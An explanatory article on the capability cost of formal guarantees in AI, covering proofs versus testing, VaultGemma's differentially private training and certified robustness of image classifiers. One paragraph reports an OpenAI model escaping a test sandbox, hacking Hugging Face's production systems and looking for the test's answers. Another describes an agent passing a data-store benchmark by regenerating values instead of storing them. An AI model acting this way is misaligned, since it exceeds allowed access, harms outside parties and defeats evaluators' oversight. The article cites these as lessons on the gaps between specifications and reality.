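# What formal guarantees cost in AI capability, and whether safety should pay for them

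## What a formal guarantee is and how it can reduce capability

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a system has a particular property in every case in a specified set. Engineers have long proved such statements about ordinary software and hardware, and some researchers now do the same for AI systems. For instance, a proof can limit how much a trained model reveals about any one person in its training data, or show that no small alteration to a photograph will change the label an image classifier gives it. Most AI developers instead rely on empirical methods, which use testing as evidence. They run the system on many inputs, pay people to attack it, fix what breaks, and release it without proof of how it will behave on untested inputs.

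A system with a proven guarantee tends to be less accurate, more expensive to build or more restricted in what it may do than one that has only passed tests. Whether the guarantee is worth these drawbacks is still debated in AI safety, partly because proofs are hardest to get for the systems that worry people most. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of safety research priorities, concluded that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurances about how frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models) behave.

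### The form of a guarantee

Formal guarantees share one sentence form:

> For every case in the set S, under the assumptions A, the property P holds, either with certainty or with probability at least 1 − δ.

P must be an exact mathematical statement, which engineers call the specification. A includes the threat model, which describes what an attacker or the environment can do. δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and it appears when the system or the proof procedure involves randomness.

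One small real example is lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of its main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. Here S is all inputs under a gigabyte, and P is that decompression restores the original. A is mostly unwritten, and requires Lean's supporting software and the computer running it to work correctly.

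*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same structure for whole AI systems. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where no proof for all inputs exists, a reliable upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification would also be acceptable.

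Testing, by contrast, gives statistical evidence about how often failures occur. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to promise guests food without peanut and sends a laboratory 300 dishes, picked at random from normal orders. All come back clean. If 1% of all dishes contained peanut, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the owner can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below α with 95% confidence takes about 3/α independent tests without a failure, so showing that fewer than one in a million dishes contain peanut would take about three million clean results. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) derives the rule as a minimum for testing laser-based object detection.

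The owner could instead ban peanuts from the building, which would mean taking satay off the menu. As long as suppliers label their goods correctly and no guest brings peanuts in, no dish can then contain them, including dishes the cook has not invented yet.

The laboratory result depends on the tested dishes resembling the ones that guests will order. That condition fails if a guest deliberately looks for the one contaminated sauce, and many people search for failures in AI systems in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

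Careful statistics can take testing some way towards a guarantee. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an algorithm that bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. A developer can look at the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, and the bound stays valid. That is a proved statement, but it concerns how often new failures turn up, and it assumes that test inputs follow the pattern of real use or differ from it in a known way. Which untested inputs fail stays open. (Testing does amount to proof when someone can test everything. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs.)

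### Soundness

A verification method is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property, but a sound method can still reject a system that has it. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes how the verifier Dafny found a real error in a short program and then, after the fix, reported a problem with an empty list that could never occur. Tests have the opposite weakness, because they can miss faults in untested cases, though a failed test normally points to a real fault.

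A verifier that avoids both kinds of error needs a lot of computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that deciding exactly whether any allowed alteration changes a neural network's answer is NP-hard, and that exact verifiers can need time that grows exponentially in the worst case. Faster verifiers compute approximate bounds and therefore raise some false alarms.

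A guarantee that is sound in theory may also fail to hold for the running system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied verifiers that bound a network's output in exact arithmetic. Deployed networks use rounded arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order and precision of the operations. The researchers built networks that detect and exploit such details of the deployment environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

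Proof checkers have had similar trouble. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. One text-handling function returned an empty string according to its logical definition but a non-empty one when compiled. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The proof worked only because it used an option that requires the user to trust the compiler as well as Lean's core checker. The core checker was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within days.

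### Where a guarantee can attach

A guarantee about an AI system can apply to the training procedure, the trained model or the software around the model. Differential privacy bounds how much any one training record can change the probability of any output of training. Because it applies to the training procedure, it holds for whatever model comes out, without anyone inspecting it. A robustness certificate applies to the trained model and proves that no allowed alteration of a given input changes that particular network's answer, so retraining the network requires a new proof.

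The software around the model is ordinary code, such as a permission check that decides which files an AI agent may open. A proof about the check can treat the model as a black box that might request anything, so the proof still holds if the model is replaced. The proof covers only the requests that the check handles. The Singapore review lists containment measures and AI-written code among the candidates for this kind of proof.

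Some properties people care about cannot yet be formally guaranteed, because nobody can state them mathematically. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proofs for machine-learning software, limits proof to what mathematics can represent. Researchers can prove that a memory-management algorithm uses less memory, but they can measure the quality of a language model's answers only with benchmarks, because it depends on statistics of the data that they do not fully understand.

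### Forms of the price

- Accuracy. The system gets more ordinary cases wrong, usually because training had to serve the proof as well as the task.
- Computation. Training a network so that a proof will go through means pushing bounds through its layers during training. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that this takes far longer than ordinary training against attacks, even on a small network, and expects the gap to widen with size.
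- Tasks. An agent whose surrounding software blocks all network access cannot leak a file over the network, and cannot book a flight either.
- Labour. Proving a program correct has traditionally taken orders of magnitude more work than testing it. AI is cutting this cost quickly, as lean-zip suggests, but a person still has to read the specification and confirm that it means what it should.
- Loose bounds. A bound can be true and too weak to use. Suppose a verifier knows only that x lies between −1 and 1, and works out x − x by treating the two terms as separate ranges. It concludes that the result lies between −2 and 2, when the result is always 0. Slack of this kind can build up through the layers of a network until the proof no longer rules anything out.

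### The cost of the property and the cost of the proof

A comparison of a proved system with an ordinary one mixes two expenses. The proved system has a safety property, which may cost something however one obtains it, and it has a proof, which may cost something more. Separating them takes a third system, one that has the property as far as tests can tell but has no proof:

> price = (score of the ordinary system − score of the best tested system with the property) + (score of that tested system − score of the proved system)

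The first bracket is the capability lost by requiring the property, and the second is the capability lost by requiring a proof of it. In an invented example, an ordinary system for sorting insurance claims handles 90 claims in 100 correctly. The best version that passes every test for not revealing personal details handles 84, and a version proven not to reveal them handles 70. The property accounts for 6 points of the 20-point loss and the proof for the other 14, but someone who compared only the ordinary and proven systems would attribute all 20 to the proof.

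There is evidence that both the guaranteed property and the need to prove it can reduce capability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a theorem about the property, for data in which many weak clues, averaged together, identify the right answer very well. An attacker can shift all the weak clues slightly at once, so any classifier that resists the attacker must ignore them and accept lower accuracy. A better proof method would not recover that accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) provides evidence about the proof, noting that the best networks with robustness proofs still lose more accuracy for the same robustness than the best networks whose robustness is only tested.

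Melis and colleagues explain that second gap. Training a network to resist alterations means minimising its error on the worst allowed alteration, which is too hard to find. Training against attacks uses the worst alteration an attack finds, which underestimates the worst-case error. Training for a proof instead uses an upper bound that overestimates this error, so the network loses accuracy defending against alterations worse than any that exist. This loss therefore depends on the methods available, and tighter or better-chosen bounds can shrink it.

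The formula's weak point is the tested system in the middle. If a stronger attack later shows that this system never had the property, its score was too high. The property then reduced capability more than the formula showed, and the proof reduced it less, but the total stays the same. For labour and computing time, where less is better, the subtractions are reversed.

### The alignment tax

People in AI safety use a broader term, "alignment tax", for the downsides of making a system safe. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance involved in ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. Aligned here means, roughly, that the system behaves as its makers intend. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason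 to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance.

According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the phrase first appeared in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had proposed in *aligning adds time* that a careful project would need at least 50% longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. One of his analogies was NASA, which wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. NASA did this through repeated review and layers of approval, so the extra expense seems to have come more from making the code reliable than from formally proving that it was.

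Later papers narrowed the term to make it measurable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. When the safety training comes with no proof, this difference is the first bracket of the formula above. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the complexity of implementing a technique as part of the tax, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques more readily when the tax is low.

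Safety measures can even improve capability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested language models on coding with and without a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. With the prompt, small models did significantly worse, but the two largest did noticeably better. However, a prompt is a very light intervention and doesn't prove anything about how the model will behave.

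### How a true guarantee can miss the danger

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification is what people need. A proof provides only verification. Even if the peanut-free kitchen never uses peanuts, its food can still harm a guest who is allergic to sesame.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between the written requirements and what people want. In one of their cases, an AI agent asked to speed up a data store achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test. It did this by noticing that the benchmark's values were predictable and regenerating them on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a data store must store what its users give it, so a proof that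 the program met the written requirements would have been correct. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software faults with machine-checked proofs, acknowledges that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

The other gap, which Krentsel and colleagues call the model gap, is between the assumed environment and the real one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. It exploited an unknown flaw in the isolation software, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A safety proof that assumed the isolation would hold would not have applied once the model got out.

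Lean-zip shows both the value and the limits of a proof. In a test described in the blog post, an AI agent attacked the library, running its code on malformed inputs more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about, and that Lean's runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct, could write past the end of a block of memory.

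Both gaps can close for a small enough system, such as the 8-bit adder that Krentsel and colleagues use as an example. If the only requirement is the right sum (modulo 256) for every pair of inputs, a specification can capture that completely, and a model can include every case. Timing, power use and heat tolerance would each need a longer specification and a more detailed model, which would create new chances to leave something out.

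## Training a language model with differential privacy: VaultGemma

Privacy for training data has an exact mathematical definition, unlike most things people want from a language model. Language models can memorise passages they trained on and repeat them word for word, including names and phone numbers that appeared on a single web page. Differential privacy limits this by bounding the influence of any one training record. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained with this protection from the first step. Google also published the training settings and test scores, so we can work out much of the capability lost to the guarantee.

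### What an epsilon of 2 permits

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take a randomised training procedure A and two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

> Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The bound covers the trained model and anything people later do with it, such as asking it a million questions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ loosens the bound by a small amount.

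VaultGemma's ε is at most 2 and its δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, including a record in the training data can make any outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as it would be without the record. Suppose that, before testing the model, a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a leaked letter was in the training data. No experiment on the model can justify raising that estimate above 88%. If the initial estimate were 1%, the limit would be about 7%.

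That bound gives only moderate protection against guesses about who was in the data, but very strong protection against extraction of a secret. If a model that never saw someone's phone number would produce it with a probability of one in ten billion, adding one sequence containing the number to the training data would raise that probability to at most 8.5 in ten billion, including the contribution of δ.

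### DP-SGD step by step

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of text sequences and calculates a gradient, which is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the direction and size of the change that would make the model predict this text better. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, alters that calculation. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, set out the standard procedure:

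1. The program draws a batch at random. In the version that is easiest to analyse, every sequence has the same small chance of entering, independently of the others.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each sequence in the batch.
3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which engineers call clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is the "noise multiplier".
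5. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the parameters with the result.

For a model with a single parameter, three sequences might have gradients of 0.4, −0.7 and 9, the last from a page with an unusual phone number. Ordinary training would average them to 2.9, almost entirely because of the phone number. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the 9 to 1 and the average to 0.23. The phone number can now shift the sum by at most 1, and the added noise makes a shift of that size hard to notice.

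Each step still leaks a little information about the training data. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total ε from the number of steps, the chance that a given sequence enters a batch, and σ. Developers usually choose ε first and use the accountant to find the least noise that achieves it.

The result holds only if the program follows the steps. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most implementations shuffle the data and split it into fixed batches because that is faster, but report an ε calculated for independent random draws. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that Google also started with ordinary batches, then switched to random draws, padding or trimming the batches to keep their size constant. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that the parts of a private training program depend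 on each other so closely that the program is hard to audit.

### Small models and huge batches

The harm noise does to learning depends mainly on batch size. The program adds the same amount of noise to every batch, so doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in blanked-out words. They trained models of about 4 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, always with batches of 1,024 sequences, and used an accountant to work out which combinations of ε and batch size could correspond to each noise level. They could then predict the best way to use a given amount of computing for almost any ε and quantity of data.

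The usual estimate of training effort is

> operations = 6 × parameters × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps

where a token is a word or part of a word. With the total fixed, a larger model has to make do with smaller batches or fewer steps. Ordinary training tolerates small batches well, since many small steps achieve about as much as a few large ones. In private training a small batch can leave the update mostly noise.

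VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. Across its billion parameters, the noise in each averaged gradient has a length of about 0.04C, while the averaged gradient can be no longer than C. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long and would overwhelm the gradient. The length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so doubling the model and halving the batch to keep compute per step the same would make the noise nearly three times as long.

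McKenna and colleagues found that with 10²² training operations, the best model size is about 100 million parameters with differential privacy and roughly 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, they suggest training on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20. More computing also eventually stops improving a private model, which ordinary scaling laws do not predict. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the gains nearly end at around 10²⁰ operations, and further progress requires more data or a larger ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

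At one level of compute the researchers examined, well-chosen settings matched the best of three standard configurations with a fifth of the operations. Private training had been less efficient partly because it was run with settings suited to something else.

### The computing bill

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 100,000 steps on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The engineers kept the sequences short to free computing power for larger batches. Multiplying steps, batch size and sequence length gives about 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens, or about four passes over the 13 trillion training tokens. By the formula above, that is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Both totals are estimates from the published settings, not Google's own figures, but the second is of the same order of magnitude as the 10²³ or so operations that McKenna and colleagues had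 predicted a well-configured private model of this size would need.

For comparison, OpenAI put the training of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. VaultGemma therefore took about as much computing as a model 175 times its size. A closer relative is Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. It trained on 2 trillion tokens according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so VaultGemma processed about 27 times as many. (Gemma 3 1B also learned from the predictions of a larger model, whose computing this ratio leaves out.)

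### The scores

The *VaultGemma* report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
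| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 1B on every test, by 3 points on social situations and by 28.5 on recalling facts. Its ARC-Challenge score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It scores higher than GPT-2 on three tests and lower on three, which is why Google describes private training as about five years behind non-private training. One or two entries need caution. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is higher than Gemma 3's and looks odd beside GPT-2's other scores. The report also labels HellaSwag as a test without worked examples, while Google's model card lists ten.

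The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B doesn't isolate the effect of privacy on capability. Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe and learned from a larger model, and both probably widen the gap. But VaultGemma was trained with far more compute, and an ordinary model trained with the same amount might well have beaten Gemma 3 1B.

Models trained without differential privacy have improved a good deal since. The smallest model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been trained from scratch with differential privacy. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

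### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to whole documents or people. Google's engineers split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one. They also sampled documents from better sources more often, so a document could appear in the data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate record.

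The guarantee weakens quickly as copies add up. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the bound for k copies is kε. Seven copies of a one-sequence document therefore have a bound of 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. The group rule is often loose, so the true leakage may be far smaller, but the proof no longer guarantees much. The guarantee is similarly weak for a person whose address appears on forty pages.

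Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answer to any question about it will be statistically similar to that of a model that never trained on the sequence. VaultGemma will generally be able to supply facts that many sequences contain. They add that where records clearly belong to particular users, it would be better to protect everything from one user. The guarantee covers only the training run. VaultGemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is non-private, and Google uses it for other models too.

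### Memorisation in tests

Google also tested for memorisation directly, by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% changed. It detected no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model. By the rule of three, a million tests without a match suggest a rate below about three in a million for this kind of prompt.

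Memorisation rates in the ordinary models have fallen from one generation to the next. The *VaultGemma* report attributes this to changes in architecture and training. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so these changes cannot explain its result. But if ordinary training keeps reducing memorisation while capability rises, a developer who worries only about verbatim copying in normal use will have less and less reason to accept VaultGemma's lower scores in exchange for the guarantee.

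The weakness of that reasoning is that the test is one attack among many. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024), by Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, re-examined five heuristic defences, which aim to protect training data without a proof. Earlier tests, which measured how well an attacker could guess whether a record was in the training data, had found little leakage. But they used weak attacks and averaged over all records, which hid the few most exposed ones. Stronger attacks on the most vulnerable records revealed about ten times as much leakage as reported.

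DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy outperformed all five defences, even though its ε was too large for the proof to give a meaningful guarantee. Clipping and a little noise apparently protect people better than the proof guarantees. A model trained this way would be a good candidate for the tested system in the middle of the price formula, because it has much of the protection but no useful proof.

It is unclear how much capability such a model would recover at VaultGemma's scale. McKenna and colleagues found that even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against guesses about membership, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. Smaller models seem to be the better choice even when training adds only a little noise.

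### Factual errors

TriviaQA, where VaultGemma lost the most, tests whether a model can recall facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether private models only recall fewer facts or also state more falsehoods. The researchers gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and asked it to write the article. A second language model then split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims that the real article supports.

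| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| 231 on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| 250 at random | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, although it has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma trails it by 6 to 11 points. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on Wikipedia science articles written after GPT-2's training data ended, even though VaultGemma had probably seen them.

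The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model whose original training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on the 355 AI and science articles, all newer than that data, mixed with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles chosen at random. On the AI articles, the FactScore was 37.7 without differential privacy, 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. On the science articles, it was 56.1, 53.6 and 53.5, respectively.

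These gaps look small next to VaultGemma's, but even ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's scores only a little. It added 4.8 points to a starting score of 32.9 on AI and 4.0 points to 52.1 on science. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 added 0.9 and 1.5 points. At ε = 8, the AI score fell slightly below its starting point, possibly by chance. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the abilities GPT-J already had.

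Automatic fact-checking makes mistakes, so five computer science students also judged claims from 30 AI-generated articles. In the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. The automatic checker's verdicts on individual claims often differed from the students', but the private model scored lower under both.

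This seems to happen partly because noise flattens the model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that it took more tokens to cover 90% of the next-token probability in privately fine-tuned models, so more probability falls on wrong continuations. The same effect appeared in a toy experiment, where they fitted a very simple model to 200 samples of invented statements linking a person, a food and a place. The more privacy noise they added to the model's counts, the larger the share of false statements it generated.

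The researchers also measured how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained a small pretrained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned no facts even with that many. A model that started from random parameters instead needed 30 appearances at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing under stricter bounds.

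The paper gives the threshold for the finished GPT-2 at ε = 1,311 as 30 in one sentence and 7 in another. The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to large models, because the experiment used only five facts at each frequency and the harm from noise depends heavily on batch size. VaultGemma, trained with half a million sequences per batch, learned some trivia at ε = 2.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

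Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason to expect some loss of accuracy from any private method. Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types that each appear only once or twice in the training set. A learner cannot tell whether a lone example is a mistake or the only example of a real type. If rare types are common as a group, the learner does best by memorising all the lone examples, because some belong to types that will come up again. Differential privacy forbids such memorisation, so a private learner must get more of the tail wrong.

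Suppose a language model that had never seen the answer to an obscure question would get it right with a probability of 0.1%. If the answer appears in a single training sequence and ε = 2, that probability can rise to at most 0.74%. Better algorithms can't raise this limit, because the guarantee is that the model can't learn much from any one sequence. The loss in capability therefore comes from the privacy property itself rather than from proving that the model has it.

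However, this argument explains much less than the full loss that researchers have measured. With four sequences, the factor grows to e⁸, or about 3,000, and the definition no longer stops the model from learning the answer. At ε = 13, the definition would allow the model to learn it from one sequence, yet DP-SGD failed at that ε in the GPT-2 experiment even with hundreds of repetitions. The definition alone does not explain this failure, though it is not known whether any practical method could do much better.

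Ertan and van Dijk looked for a limit in DP-SGD itself. For one pass over shuffled data in M steps, they proved that at least one of these must hold:

> σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

Here κ measures how much better than random guessing an attacker can do at telling whether a record was in the data. It is 0 for perfect privacy and about 0.71 for none. With M = 100,000 steps, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 0.21 or κ is at least 0.32. At κ = 0.32, an attacker could be wrong only about 27% of the time, whether the record was present or absent, compared with 50% for guessing. More steps barely relax the requirement, and at a trillion steps the threshold for σ is still 0.13. The same limit holds, up to a constant factor, when batches are independent random draws.

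In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at these levels substantially reduced accuracy. VaultGemma's noise multiplier, σ, was 0.614, about three times the threshold for 100,000 steps, although its run made several passes and the theorem covers only one. The theorem sets a minimum for σ, but the harm to learning depends on σ divided by the batch size. A developer with enough data and computing power can therefore meet the minimum and use a bigger batch to reduce the harm, as Google did.

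Ertan and van Dijk also trace the limit to the assumed attacker, who sees every noisy update during training and knows the sum of everyone else's contributions. People who download VaultGemma see only the final parameters, so some of the noise defends against an attack that nobody outside Google could carry out. A proof for the weaker attacker might allow less noise for the same ε, which would mean that part of the lost capability was due to the current proof's assumptions.

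### Private fine-tuning on public data

Developers usually limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by doing most of the training without it. They train a model on public text without privacy, then fine-tune it on the sensitive records with DP-SGD. The model gains its general knowledge of language in the first stage, so it has less to learn in the second, where DP-SGD adds noise. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has fine-tuned models this way with several billion parameters, well beyond the size of VaultGemma. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the approach to a model that suggests code, aiming to adapt it to a user's or project's own code without exposing that code to others.

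Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini object that text on the web can still raise privacy concerns. People's personal details end up there by accident or because of someone else, and a model that memorises them in pretraining is private only with respect to its fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report argues for private training from scratch on the same grounds. Fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised earlier, and calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security, especially if attackers can download the parameters.

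The three researchers also doubt the good scores. If the "private" test data resembles the public data, the model may have learned most of the task from public data, without privacy protection, and the score is weak evidence about performance on data unlike anything on the web. Ramesh and colleagues chose articles newer than GPT-J's training data for this reason, and private fine-tuning on them retained little of the available gain.

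How well the approach works therefore depends on which public data a developer starts with. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) presents DP-MixMin, a method for making that choice privately. It trains a small model on each public dataset and splits the sensitive data in two. With the first part, it uses a version of DP-SGD to find the weighted combination of the small models that best predicts the sensitive data. It then trains the main model on public data mixed in those proportions and fine-tunes it privately on the second part. Only a few mixing weights are learned from the first part, so noise does far less damage than it would across a billion parameters. Because the two parts do not overlap, the overall ε is the larger of the two stages' values, not their sum.

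Chen and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays and on emails from the energy company Enron. On the X-rays, it raised the average AUC by up to 0.037 over the alternatives. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.) On the emails, where the guarantee covered everything from one user, it cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 16%. These are useful gains, made without weakening the privacy guarantee for the sensitive dataset. But the "public" X-rays were also images of hospital patients, and the guarantee does not cover them.

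## Image classifiers with certified robustness

Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, a robustness proof covers one finished network, and usually one picture at a time. The networks here are image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a good classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. They have since built defences whose robustness is tested and others whose robustness is proved, using the same network design and scoring them on the same pictures. This makes it easier than for VaultGemma to separate the capability lost to robustness from the capability lost to proving it.

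### The perturbation radius

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of brightness values, three per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust has to state how far an attacker may change these values, a limit called the perturbation radius. Researchers usually measure it in one of two ways, after dividing the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 an attacker may change every value by up to 8 of the original brightness levels. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so at an ℓ2 radius of 1 an attacker may change one value from 0 to 1, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

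A classifier is robust at a picture if it gives the correct label to every version of the picture within the radius. There are too many versions to test them all. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. At a radius of 8/255, each value has up to 17 possible settings, so a single picture can have about 10^3,780 versions.

### Training against attacks and training for a proof

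Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss on any allowed version of the picture, is too hard to compute during training, so developers use a stand-in from below or from above:

> loss under an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand term. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed alteration and calculates whether raising or lowering each brightness value would increase the loss. It moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls any value that has left the allowed range back into it, and repeats. The network then trains on the resulting picture.

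A low loss under an attack may only mean that the attack is weak. To save time, some developers train against an attack that takes a single large step. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network can then stay highly resistant to that attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to about 0%. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

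Certified training instead minimises the right-hand term, the upper bound. If that bound is low enough, no allowed alteration can change the answer, including alterations that no one has tried.

### Interval bounds

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation. A program describes the possible values of each number in the network by a centre μ and a radius r, then carries both through the layers. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the rule is

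> new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, work through a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.) The sum lies between −2 and 2, ReLU narrows that to between 0 and 2, and the output therefore also lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output is never negative.

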